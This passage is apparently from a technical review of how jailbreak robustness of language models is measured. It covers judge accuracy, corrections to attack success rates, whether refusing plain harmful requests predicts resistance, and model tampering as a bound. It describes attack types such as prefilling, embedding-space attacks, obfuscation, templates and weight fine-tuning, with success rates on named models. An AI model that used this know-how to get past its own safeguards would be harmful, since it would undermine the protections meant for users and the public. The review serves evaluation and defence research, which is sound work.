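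Keyword scoring is clearly inaccurate for attacks in low-resource languages. Nguyen and colleagues read Vicuna's 50 final answers to these attacks and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. These answers contain no refusal, but they give the attacker nothing useful.

The language model judge may still be wrong in other cases. Nobody has checked it against human labels, and two of the attacks (persuasion and guided rewording) used the same Qwen3 model to write prompts or choose between them. The judge gave persuasion a 100% success rate against Vicuna, while the classifier gave it 18%. Some of the disagreement between the three scoring methods arose because they chose differently which answer to score when an attack produced several. The attempt budget can also reverse a ranking. On Vicuna, repeated rewording beat the fictional scenario 64% to 32%, but lost 16% to 66%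 after the researchers changed the number and arrangement of attempts.

The results are more encouraging for comparisons between models. When scores are averaged over the eight attacks, all three judges rank Vicuna as the weakest model, Qwen3 next and Llama 2 as the strongest. They agree on this order even though their scores differ widely (Vicuna's average is 87% by keywords, 28% by the classifier and 47% by the language model judge). A validation study mainly needs judges to agree on the order of models, but three models are too few to rely on.

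Keyword scoring also gave a result fairly close to the language model judge's when there was no attack, at 12.7% against 8.0%. A model that receives a plain harmful request usually either refuses in familiar words or helps. Attacks produce more answers that keywords can't classify, such as translations, evasions and nonsense. A keyword list may be good enough for measuring a refusal rate but useless for scoring the attacks it is supposed to predict.

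The accuracy of keyword matching depends on the attack. In Wan and colleagues' test of a gradient search attack, keyword matching identified 41 of the 48 successful attempts but also labeled 27 failed attempts as successes.

### False positives add up over many attempts

Judges have a harder task when an attacker makes many attempts and needs only one success. Nguyen and colleagues tested Llama 2 by collecting 100 answers to each plain request. Keyword matching found at least one success for every request, the classifier for 80%, the language model judge for 50%, and an informal reading for about 42%. Some of the answers that keyword matching counted as successes were incoherent text that happened to include words from the request.

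A judge's mistakes add up over many attempts, just as an attacker's chances of success do. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently of one another, a request with 100 harmless answers has a 63% chance of counting as broken. An error rate of 0.01% has the same effect over 10,000 attempts. An error rate of 0.7% could have produced the 50% result for Llama 2 without a single harmful answer. The informal reading suggests that most of those successes were real, but the judge's score alone could not have shown that.

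Real mistakes cluster on requests where harmless answers look harmful, so this calculation overstates how many requests they affect. Judges also rarely mistake an outright refusal for a success. But on answers that don't refuse, even good judges are wrong far more than 1% of the time. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judging methods on 330 such answers. The best, JADES, splits each request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each. It wrongly flagged 3.9% of the unsuccessful answers. At that rate, with 18 independent answers per request, a judge would count more than half of the unbroken requests as broken.

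A judge with a good record on single answers can therefore still fail in a test that keeps the best of many. One practical remedy is to have people read the answers that decided the result. An attack on 300 requests may generate hundreds of thousands of answers, but people would often need to read no more than a few hundred per model if they checked each request's flagged answers only until they found a real success.

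### Are judges no better than a coin flip?

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) claim in *A Coin Flip for Safety* that judges do only slightly better than chance in adversarial tests. They sent 100 harmful requests to four open models, both unchanged and under several attacks, and used a version of StrongREJECT trained for the purpose to select the answers it scored as harmful. People rated 6,642 of these answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful.

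The researchers ran four other judges on 2,746 of the answers, half of them harmful and half harmless. Average accuracy was between 50% and 60%, where guessing would give 50%. For a judge called JailJudge, on answers from Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC (the probability that a judge scores a random harmful answer above a random harmless one) ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack. Chance is 0.5, so choosing a different cut-off for labelling answers harmful would hardly help.

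The choice of which answers to label explains much of this result. People labelled only answers that a judge had already flagged as harmful, so every harmless answer in the sample was one that this judge had misclassified. Judges tend to make similar mistakes. Suppose an attack produces 10,000 answers, of which 300 are harmful, and one judge flags those 300 plus 300 harmless ones. A second judge flags all 300 harmful answers and 270 of the same harmless ones. The second judge classifies 97% of all the answers correctly, but only 55% of the 600 that the first judge flagged.

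Schwinn and colleagues chose this design because most attempts fail, and labelling a random sample would have used up their budget on obvious refusals. So "slightly better than a coin flip" describes how judges perform on an unusually hard set of answers, not on everything an attack produces.

More worryingly, by the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers harmful, which gives StrongREJECT a precision of 22% on this mix of attacks. The paper reverses the percentages and reports 78% as harmful, but it also reports that ratings become less common from 1 up to 5, which fits 22% better. It is also inconsistent about the number of labels (6,642 or 6,442), the number of attacks (four or five) and the average accuracy (53% or 57%). The raters counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would never work, so a stricter rule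 would have made the precision lower still.

Judge errors can change which attack looks best. One attack makes as many as 10,000 slightly different attempts per request, which gives a judge many chances to be wrong. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate before Schwinn and colleagues corrected for the judge's precision and the lowest afterwards.

Using several judges may not solve the problem. On some requests the four judges were almost unanimous and still disagreed with people. When three of them misjudged an answer, the fourth judge's accuracy was as low as 17%. This is a further reason to be careful with Beyer and colleagues' two-classifier rule.

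### How judges do on less selective samples

Judges score well above chance in other studies. Mu's 330 answers were also a hard set, because they included no refusals and people counted only 73 as successes. A judge that flagged nothing would have matched the human labels on 78% of the answers. JADES matched them on 95.2% and StrongREJECT on 93.0%. The judge from JailbreakBench, a public set of jailbreak tests, matched them on 85.5%, but its precision was only 64.7%.

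*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested a widely used classifier from HarmBench, another public set of harmful requests. On 596 answers with human labels, the classifier had 90% accuracy, 0.835 precision and 0.974 recall. Three general-purpose language models had similar or better precision but missed many harmful answers, with recall between 0.06 and 0.65. The models were small and Gao did not tune their instructions, so this is a weak test of what language model judges can do. Wan and colleagues gave GPT-4o four sets of instructions and got recall between 0.67 and 0.85. Gao also found that changes in presentation can alter a judge's verdict even when the harmful content stays the same.

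Gao's test favored the HarmBench classifier because the 596 answers came from the classifier's own validation set. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis, reports that its labels matched human labels on 78.3% of a different set of 200 jailbreak prompts and answers. On Wan and colleagues' 1,040 answers, its precision was 0.82, similar to what Gao found, but its recall was only 0.56 because it missed 21 of the 48 successes, many of them fake news and fake reviews.

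A judge can have high overall accuracy and still miss many successful attacks. The classifier classified 97% of Wan and colleagues' answers correctly but missed nearly half of the successful attacks. Because 95% of the answers came from failed attacks, a judge that flagged nothing would have been 95% accurate.

### Disagreements about what counts as harm

Judges apply different definitions of harm, so some disagreements are not mistakes. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the judge.

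Some judges check only whether an answer complies with the request, while others check whether it could do any damage. A model in Wan and colleagues' experiment answered a request for fake news with an obviously absurd story about pirates. Two judges flagged the story as violent, and two others treated it as parody. The human labels combined these two standards. For weapons or hacking, an answer with steps towards the goal counted as a success even if the steps would not work, but fake news had to be believable enough to cause harm. One author labelled all 1,040 answers, so another reader might have decided some cases differently.

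The eight judges in the study agreed on 928 of the answers. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 successes that determine the success rate. The rate also depended on the cut-off for harm. One GPT-4o judge rated harm from 1 to 5, and the success rate was 4.6% when a score of 3 or higher counted as a success but 1.3% when only a 5 did.

### Correcting a success rate for judge error

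With a sample of human labels, researchers can correct for some of these errors. Multiplying the observed rate by precision removes the false alarms, and dividing by recall adds back the harmful answers that the judge missed:

true rate = observed rate × precision / recall.

With Gao's figures for the HarmBench classifier, an observed rate of 40% becomes 0.40 × 0.835 / 0.974, or about 34%. Gao recommends multiplying by precision alone. That makes little difference for this classifier, but it would be badly wrong for a judge that misses most harmful answers. One of Gao's language-model judges had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.17. If it flagged 10% of answers, the full formula would give a true rate of about 54%, while precision alone would give 9.4%.

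However, precision does not carry over from one attack to another, because it depends on how many of the answers are harmful. Gao's figures imply that 270 of the 596 answers were harmful and that the classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the rest. If the classifier makes mistakes at the same rate on an attack that never works, it will flag about 16% of the answers, and its precision will be zero. Applying the precision from Gao's sample would correct the 16% to 14%, when the true rate is 0%.

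The false positive rate (FPR), here 16%, does not have this problem. Rearranging the formula for a judge's expected measured rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (recall − FPR).

This formula correctly turns an observed 16% into 0%, and turns an observed 40% into about 30%, rather than the 34% that precision and recall gave. Both formulas apply to rates that count single answers. For a rate that counts the best of many attempts, researchers would need to measure how often the whole procedure wrongly declares a request broken.

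### Which errors change the order of models?

If the judge's false positive rate and recall are the same for every model, the observed attack success rate rises linearly with the true rate. The models stay in the same order, and apart from extra noise, the correlation with the safety metric does not change. A judge could therefore exaggerate every success rate and still be good enough for a validation study that only needs to rank models.

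Errors that vary between models do more damage. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) reports that, after human review, the HarmBench classifier's false positive rate was 3% for Claude 3 Opus but 43% for a model with circuit breaker training. Suppose these are shares of the flagged answers, and the classifier reports attack success rates of 40% for Claude 3 Opus and 50% for the other model. Removing the false positives leaves about 39% and 29%, which reverses the models' order.

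Schwinn and colleagues suggest that circuit breaker training may make a model's outputs hard to judge because it trains the model to produce garbled text when someone asks for unsafe content. A judge's precision may therefore change as training goes on. This could introduce error into Beyer and colleagues' comparison of copies saved at different stages of training, although their two-classifier rule should remove some of it.

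Wan and colleagues found that two automated judges ranked Llama 2 and Llama 3 in opposite orders. The HarmBench classifier put attack success at 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, while OpenAI's moderation service put it at 3.5% and 7.7%. By the human labels, the rates were 4.2% and 5.0%, a difference that could easily be chance. The HarmBench classifier missed much of Llama 3's misinformation. The moderation service, which evaluates only the answer, flagged 32 of Llama 3's apparent refusals, mostly because they mentioned bombs or other weapons.

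The two models were almost equally resistant, so an error of a few percentage points was enough to decide which one looked safer. When the difference was larger, the choice of judge did not change the ranking. By all eight judges' scores, disabling refusals inside the model worked better than the gradient search attack, by margins of 58 to 91 percentage points.

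## Does refusing plain harmful requests predict resistance to attack?

The best evidence that refusing plain harmful requests predicts resistance to attack comes from Beyer and colleagues, who made more than 7 million jailbreak attempts on 33 open models and compared the results with three metrics that take little compute. The simplest metric, the share of plain harmful requests that a model answers, ranked the models in nearly the same order as the attacks did. A 2026 benchmark of 18 newer and mostly larger models found only a weak relationship, but it used much weaker attacks.

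### Three cheap metrics against six attacks

Beyer and colleagues built their ground truth from six published attacks. Two search for text that, when added after a request, makes a model more likely to comply. The others use a model trained to write such text, a genetic search that recombines jailbreaks, a second language model that keeps rewording the request, and a set of human-written templates. Attackers usually send only the final prompt from a search, but Beyer and colleagues also tried the intermediate prompts, which made the attacks stronger.

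Their three proxy metrics were the success rates of much quicker tests. In direct prompting, they sent each of the 300 requests unchanged and collected one answer. In prefilling, they wrote the opening words of the model's answer as if it had already agreed, and let the model continue. The embedding-space attack directly adjusts the lists of numbers (embeddings) into which a model converts text before processing it. Because it changes these numbers instead of looking for words that would produce them, it requires a copy of the model and can't be carried out by typing. It took about five seconds per request, and the other two tests took about one.

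These are the rank correlations with the full set of attacks across six model families:

| Cheap metric | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Embedding-space attack | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Prefilling | 0.79 | 0.61 |

(The paper prints the last two pairs of figures without labels. The table assigns them in the order in which the paper names the metrics, which fits its conclusion that prefilling is generally the worst.)

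Ignoring ties, a Kendall coefficient of 0.83 means that direct prompting ordered about 92% of model pairs correctly. It was much worse at predicting the level of attack success. Most models answered fewer than 5% of plain requests, and the attacks succeeded almost every time on the rest, so a straight line fit the results badly.

The paper's abstract reports that direct prompting and the embedding-space attack achieve correlations of 0.87 (Pearson) and 0.94 (Spearman), which is easy to misread as one test achieving both. The 0.94 is direct prompting's rank correlation across families. Its Pearson coefficient there was small, so the 0.87 must belong to the embedding-space attack, which gave better linear fits. Beyer and colleagues' abstract on the workshop's website gives 0.86 and 0.97 instead.

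Results within a single model family were similar. Among variants of Llama 3 8B, direct prompting ranked the models at least as well as the other two metrics but had the worst linear fit. During circuit breaker training, all three metrics generally rose and fell with the attack results. According to the paper's text, direct prompting gave significantly better rankings here, but according to the figure's caption, the three metrics were about equally good.

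Beyer and colleagues repeated this comparison with continuous adversarial training, which trains a model to withstand embedding-space attacks. All three metrics again correlated highly with the attack results, but the comparison included only four saved copies, and a random ordering of four would match the attack ranking exactly one time in 24. The embedding-space metric may also be less reliable for models trained this way, because training against a test can improve the test score more than the resistance it is supposed to predict.

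### Why the order can hold when the level does not

It may seem odd that answers to a few plain requests could rank models by how they withstand hundreds of attacks. A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose that a model's refusal margin varies from request to request along a bell curve, and that the model answers whenever the margin falls below zero. Suppose also that an attack lowers every margin by s standard deviations. If m is the average margin, in standard deviations, and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z, then

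plain success rate = Φ(−m)

attack success rate = Φ(s − m).

With s = 2.5, compliance rates of 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 5% on plain harmful requests become attack success rates of 11%, 28%, 57% and 80%. The order is the same on both tests, but the relationship is sharply curved, much as Beyer and colleagues found.

This depends on s being the same for every model. If one developer trains its model to recognise a particular attack, s will fall for that model alone. That model could then resist the attack better than a model that answers fewer plain requests. For example, if it answers 1% of plain requests and has s = 1.5, the attack would succeed 20% of the time, compared with 66% for a model that answers 0.1% and has s = 3.5.

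### How many requests are enough?

Direct prompting needs enough requests to catch rare failures. A model that answers 1% of plain harmful requests has a 61% chance of answering none in a test of 50, but only a 5% chance in a test of 300. Beyer and colleagues found that direct prompting gave better rankings than the embedding-space attack with 50 or more requests, and worse ones with fewer. They expected direct prompting to need more requests as models improved.

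A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure needs roughly 3/p requests, where p is the true failure rate. That means 300 requests at 1%, 3,000 at 0.1% and 30,000 at 0.01%. In the bell-curve example, attackers break the models with the last two rates 28% and 11% of the time, a difference that matters to anyone choosing between them. At one second each, 30,000 requests would take a little over eight hours, compared with six days for the attacks. Finding 30,000 distinct requests that are clearly harmful would be harder.

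Many models now refuse nearly all plain harmful requests. Stanford AIMS Lab lists *SimpleSafetyTests*, a test of 100 blunt harmful requests, as saturated, with results for 81 models. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) reports that a group of frontier models gave harmful answers to 3.84% of harmful prompts in their original wording.

Frontier models still differ in how well they resist attacks. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested what it would cost to get four of them to assist reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each but did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will get help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini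 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. If all of these models refused every request in a test of 300 plain harmful requests, the test would do little to predict these differences.

### Looking beneath a refusal

Looking at more than one answer to each request also gives more information. Beyer and colleagues always took the model's most likely next word, so their metric missed any harmful answers the model could have given with other word choices. When Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each plain request, their language model judge labeled at least one answer harmful for half of the requests.

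Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, estimated the probability of a harmful answer without waiting for the model to produce one. At each of eight steps, they followed at most two of the model's most likely next tokens (words or parts of words), which gives up to 256 openings to an answer. They then had a second model label each opening as harmful or safe, and added up the probabilities of the harmful ones.

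Kapoor and colleagues tried this on four small open models. All four refused all 100 plain requests when they gave only their most likely answer. The average probability of a harmful opening was 0.211 for Mistral 7B, 0.004 for each of the two Qwen2.5 models and 0.002 for Llama 3.1 8B. They then put requests into 18 jailbreak templates and sampled 100 answers per template. Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 76.7% of the requests, and the other three models did so for every request.

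The model with the lowest hidden probability was also the hardest to break, although the four models' refusal rates did not differ. But Mistral was no easier to break than the Qwen models, even though its hidden probability was about fifty times theirs. When Kapoor and colleagues applied their probability measure to the templates themselves, Mistral scored slightly safer than the Qwen models, at 0.782 against about 0.906. The attack results are also hard to interpret at the top of the scale, because each request had 1,800 chances to produce an answer that the judge flagged by mistake. The method might still help with the floor effect, but four models are too few to show whether it ranks models reliably.

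### How far does the original result reach?

Beyer and colleagues say their models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, which is true of nearly all of them. Frontier models are much larger, and their developers often add separate filters. More than half of the models in the study also derive from Meta's Llama 3 series, including a copy with only one step of circuit breaker training, which must be almost identical to the original. Beyer and colleagues call for further tests with other attacks and larger models.

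The attacks were also weaker than a determined attacker's would be. Several of them adapt to the target model by using its outputs or internal numbers to improve a prompt, but Beyer and colleagues ran every algorithm with its recommended settings and did not redesign any of them to defeat a particular defence. One attack used a text generator trained on successful attacks on Llama 2, which may have made it relatively stronger against related models. Models with unusual defences could therefore look more robust in this test than they would against someone who had studied those defences.

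### A contrary result from 18 newer models

In *ForesightSafety Bench*, Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, including recent versions of Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen, on plain requests and jailbreaks. They sent each request on its own and inside each of five jailbreak templates. The published percentages imply that there were 300 requests. GPT-4o judged the answers. The rates below are shares of answers and cover eight of the models.

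| Model | Harmful answers to plain requests | Harmful answers with templates |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 11.67% | 45.33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.33% | 33.07% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 3.33% | 1.73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.00% | 0.27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.33% | 30.47% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.33% | 11.07% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00% | 4.33% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.00% | 0.07% |

Across all 18 models, the rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.30, with an approximate 95% interval of −0.2 to 0.67. Plain requests did identify the two weakest models, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the correlation among the other 16 is zero. Tong and colleagues also ran a separate set of requests about industries such as finance and healthcare, for which the correlation is 0.26.

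The floor effect explains some of this, but probably not most of it. Most of the plain rates are based on fewer than ten harmful answers, so chance could easily swap the ranks of neighbouring models. But chance accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in plain rates, even with the most extreme model left out. With that much noise, a true correlation of 0.94 should still have appeared as about 0.8.

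The results for their science requests were similar. For nearly every model, about 23% to 26% of the answers to plain requests counted as harmful, so there was no floor effect. Under attack, the Claude models had consistently low rates, while several others exceeded 50%. The rates on plain requests were too similar to predict these differences, perhaps because many of the requests looked like legitimate science questions.

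A better explanation may be that the attacks poorly represented what a real attacker would do. All five templates came from a public collection, so developers can train their models to recognise them. Three of the 18 models gave fewer harmful answers with the templates than without them. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) shows that templates can make strong models look safer than they are. One family of fixed templates almost never worked on Fable 5 or Opus 4.8, while an adaptive search succeeded in about 5% to 9% of its attempts on the three Claude models in the study.

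The choice of unit also matters. Tong and colleagues averaged over the templates, while Beyer and colleagues counted a request as broken if any of 727 prompts worked. The two studies differ in their models, attacks, judges and units, so we can't tell which difference explains the drop in correlation from 0.94 to 0.30. But the high correlation doesn't hold for every set of models and attacks.

### A small replication, and the type of attack

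In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) got a result much closer to the original. They gave seven open models 50 plain requests and 50 prompts for each of four attack types. The rank correlation between the rate on plain requests and the average rate under attack is about 0.90.

This is weaker support than it looks, because four of the seven models tied at zero on plain requests even though their average rates under attack ranged from 21.5% to 32.5%. Niloy and Rahaman have also not yet validated their judge, Phi-4, against human labels, and a non-expert labeller found much lower rates of harm in a preliminary check. Phi-4 was also one of the seven models under test, and it judged most of the answers that Niloy and Rahaman counted as harmful to be only partially harmful.

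Their results suggest that refusal of plain harmful requests predicts resistance to some attacks better than others. For hypothetical framing, where the attacker presents a request as fiction or a thought experiment, the rank correlation with plain requests is again about 0.90. For obfuscation, where the attacker encodes or disguises the words, it is about 0.43. Llama 3 8B gave no harmful answers to plain requests and had the lowest average attack rate, but it had the second-highest rate under obfuscation, at 64%. This makes sense if a model must recognise a harmful request to refuse it, because a test in plain English doesn't check whether the model recognises the same request when it is encoded or disguised.

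Refusal rates from different studies should not be ranked together. Kapoor and colleagues recorded no failures on plain requests for Mistral 7B, while Niloy and Rahaman recorded a failure rate of 46% with their main judge and 16% with a list of refusal phrases. The studies used different requests and sampling methods, and may have used different versions of the model.

### Public safety rankings

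Public rankings could provide a much larger test if they reported plain and adversarial results separately for the same models. MLCommons came close with an earlier version of its jailbreak benchmark, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*. It graded 39 anonymous systems on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent, once on plain requests and once under attack. Twenty-nine systems dropped one grade under attack, six dropped two and four stayed the same.

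These results are compatible with plain grades predicting the ranking under attack fairly well, since the order would stay the same if every system dropped by one grade. Three systems had the highest plain grade, Very Good. Under attack, two of them fell to Good, the best grade any system got, and the third fell to Fair. Five others fell from Good to Poor. MLCommons gives only grades for these systems, which are too coarse to show how well plain requests rank systems that share a grade.

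Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched the most recent ranking, the Safety Index, on 1 December 2026. The index combines five tests into one score (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). It rewards both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, since otherwise a model that refused everything would come first. One of the five tests, AA-Safety-Adversarial, checks whether models still refuse harmful requests under common adversarial techniques.

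The combined score can't show whether plain refusals predict resistance to attack, because it includes the adversarial test. Removing that test would still leave adversarial prompts in the score, because another component uses prompts from *FORTRESS* (2025), a set of adversarial prompts that human experts wrote about weapons, terrorism and crime. A fair test would compare each model's refusal rate on the unaltered requests alone with its result on AA-Safety-Adversarial.

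It would also need to separate open models from proprietary ones. Artificial Analysis runs open models locally without separate filters, but tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, where such filters may block plainly worded requests but miss disguised ones.

### Plain requests to agents

The floor effect is smaller when models act as agents, which use software tools as well as write answers. Arena, a company best known for ranking models by users' votes, published a safety ranking of 15 open-weight agents in December 2026. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (*首份AI智能体安全榜出炉*, 2026), Arena picked 735 harmful requests from 180,000 real conversations and ran each one five times per model in an offline environment.

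The agents complied in about 15% of runs on average, from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Differences this large are easy to measure with 735 requests, so an agent test might rank models that all score near zero in ordinary chat. The published figures include no attack results for the same agents, so they can't show whether this ranking predicts resistance to attack.

MiniMax M3.1 Flash complied with 68.3% of requests at least once in five runs. If every run had had the average 44.2% chance of compliance, independent of the other runs, the figure would have been 95%. The model must have complied with some requests almost every time and refused others almost every time, so a tester with a fixed number of runs would learn more from new requests than from repeats.

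Counting refusals is also less reliable with agents. When an agent began by using a tool, it went on to comply 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% when it began by replying in words. In 29.5% of cases, the agent refused only after taking an action, so a tester who read just the final answer would have recorded a refusal and missed the action.

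## Can tampering with a model's internals predict attacks through prompts?

Beyer and colleagues' embedding-space attack, which ranked models nearly as well as plain requests did, changes numbers inside the model instead of the wording of a prompt. Anyone who has a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, can also fine-tune it (train it a little more on chosen examples) or alter its activations (the numbers it computes while reading a text). Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) call all of these methods model tampering. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, they tested whether tampering can predict how a model will fare against prompts that nobody has tried yet.

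The idea comes from engineers, who design buildings to carry several times the expected load. Most users of a chatbot can only send it text, so tampering with its internals puts the model under more stress than they could. Tampering can also take little compute. The most compute-intensive prompt search in the study ran the model between 5,120 and 25,600 times, while fine-tuning took 50 training steps or fewer. Tampering doesn't always save compute, though, since a lighter prompt search needed only 630 runs, about as many as the attacks on activations.

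### Eleven attacks on 65 versions of one model

Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to try to remove its knowledge of hazardous biology. They measured that knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%. They saved eight checkpoints per method and added one public model, for a total of 65 models.

Each model faced five prompt attacks: two searches guided by the model's gradients, one guided by how probable the text is, one that used a second language model, and one prompt written by hand. The six tampering attacks altered the embeddings, altered activations deeper in the model, deleted 15% of the weights (pruning), fine-tuned the model on harmless text, and fine-tuned it on biology papers in two ways. An attack's success was measured by how much it raised the WMDP-Bio score.

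These are the scores for the best checkpoint from each method:

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure of language memory (ELM) | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| Circuit breakers | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Representation noising | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| Random misdirection with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% |
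| PullBack & proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% |

The original model scored 70% without an attack, so tampering undid most of the unlearning for every method except TAR. On 64 of the 65 models, the stronger of the two biology fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks.

Some of these models were barely usable, so Che and colleagues gave each one a weight in their correlations:

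weight = (fall in WMDP-Bio score − fall in general ability) / (original WMDP-Bio score − 0.25).

The circuit breaker model's weight is (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45, or about 0.96. TAR's weight is only 0.09 because the model had lost most of its fluency. With these weights, four of the tampering attacks (on embeddings, on deeper activations, by pruning and by harmless fine-tuning) correlated positively with the best prompt attack.

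### Predicting a result and bounding it

A test predicts the result of prompt attacks if models that score higher on it also do worse under those attacks. It bounds the result from above if its score is never lower than theirs. Neither property implies the other, as three invented models show:

| Model | Best prompt attack | Heavy tampering | Light tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 92% | 2% |
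| B | 30% | 90% | 15% |
| C | 60% | 91% | 40% |

Heavy tampering gives a valid upper bound on the success rate of prompt attacks for all three models, but its rank correlation with that rate is −0.5. Light tampering ranks the models perfectly but underestimates the rate for all three. Suppose a developer will release a model only if prompt attacks succeed at most 10% of the time. Model A qualifies, but the developer can't tell that from its heavy tampering score of 92%, because the upper bound would have to be 10% or lower.

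The eight unlearning methods follow much the same pattern. The best tampering attack beat the best prompt attack on all eight checkpoints, but the rank correlation between their scores is about −0.16, or about 0.3 if we compare how much each attack raised the score. Eight models are too few to distinguish either correlation from zero. The only low bound was 36%, for the TAR model, which few people would want to use.

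OpenAI has used tampering to get a cautious estimate of risk before a release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the company's open model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which was below the company's "High" capability threshold in both fields, and this contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. They were estimating what people could do with access to the weights, but the same reasoning applies to attacks through prompts. If a model scores low enough after tampering, evaluators can conclude that the risk from prompts is acceptable without predicting exactly how well those attacks would work.

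One reason for loose bounds is that fine-tuning can recover abilities that no attacker would find a prompt for. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes an extreme case, in which models show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password. Fine-tuning on a few good examples was often enough to bring the abilities back without the password.

Fine-tuning might also teach the model something new, as *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) warns. New learning probably explains little of what Che and colleagues saw. For six of the eight methods, a single training step on 64 examples of non-hazardous biology raised the score by more than 25 points, which is hard to explain unless most of the hazardous knowledge was still in the model.

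### Does tampering improve a prediction?

An evaluator could predict the worst prompt attack's success more accurately by combining the results of a few prompt attacks with some tampering results. Che and colleagues fitted linear regressions that predicted the worst prompt attack's success from the results of other attacks. They held out all the models from one unlearning method at a time, and one prompt attack at a time. When the regressions used four predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.83 with tampering attacks included and 0.77 without them.

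Some of that gain may come from having more combinations to choose from. They compared the best set of prompt attacks alone with the best set of any kind. With five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks available, the first was the best of 5 sets and the second was the best of 330, which included the original 5. The second set's score could not have been lower, even if tampering added nothing. They also note that each of the five best sets of three attacks included a tampering attack, but so would 91% of sets drawn at random.

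Tampering did not consistently help predict the average prompt attack. The prompt attacks already correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97, so another test could add little to the prediction.

A harder test used the UK AI Security Institute's own attack. Only the authors affiliated with the institute knew how it worked, so the others could not have picked tampering methods to match it. Correlations were weaker than before, though pruning and harmless fine-tuning still correlated with the attack's success. The stronger fine-tuning attack did at least as well as the institute's attack on 60 of the 65 models (92%), compared with 98% for the published prompt attacks. Someone relying on the bound should therefore expect more exceptions from a new attack.

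Results carried over less well to a new task. Scores on the institute's own test of biology capabilities correlated with WMDP-Bio scores at 0.64. Che and colleagues subtracted the part of each score that WMDP-Bio predicted, then checked whether tampering results on WMDP-Bio could predict the rest. Except for pruning and harmless fine-tuning, the tampering results predicted it only weakly. A tampering test on biology questions therefore may not help an evaluator worried about cyber attacks.

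### Do prompts and tampering exploit the same weakness?

Che and colleagues argue that tampering should help predict attacks through prompts because different attacks exploit models in related ways. Their main evidence comes from principal component analysis. This method replaces the eleven attack results for each model with a few weighted sums that keep as much of the variation between models as possible. Three sums explained 89% of that variation.

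That is weaker evidence than it sounds. Judging by their description, Che and colleagues did not put the attacks on a common scale, and fine-tuning raised scores far more than prompts did. If the results of each of the two biology fine-tuning attacks had a standard deviation of 15 points, those of each of the other nine attacks had one of 3 points, and no two attacks were correlated, three components would still explain 86% of the variation. In the real data, the first component mainly separated those two fine-tuning attacks from the rest, and tampering attacks generally correlated less with prompt attacks than prompt attacks did with each other. Che and colleagues suggest in their appendix that tampering works through distinct mechanisms.

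Some evidence from activations suggests that tampering and jailbreak prompts work through a shared mechanism. When a model is about to refuse, its activations tend to shift in a particular direction. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that jailbreak prompts suppress this shift, and proposes removing the direction from the activations to simulate a worst-case jailbreak. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) found that the position of a model's activations along a similar direction strongly predicts whether a jailbreak will work. That study measured the activations without altering them.

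Prompt attacks differ in which internal signals they suppress. *HARC* (2026) separates a direction for refusal from one for recognising harm, and compares how three jailbreaks affect them as the model reads the prompt. One jailbreak suppressed only the refusal signal, another suppressed only the harm signal, and the third suppressed both.

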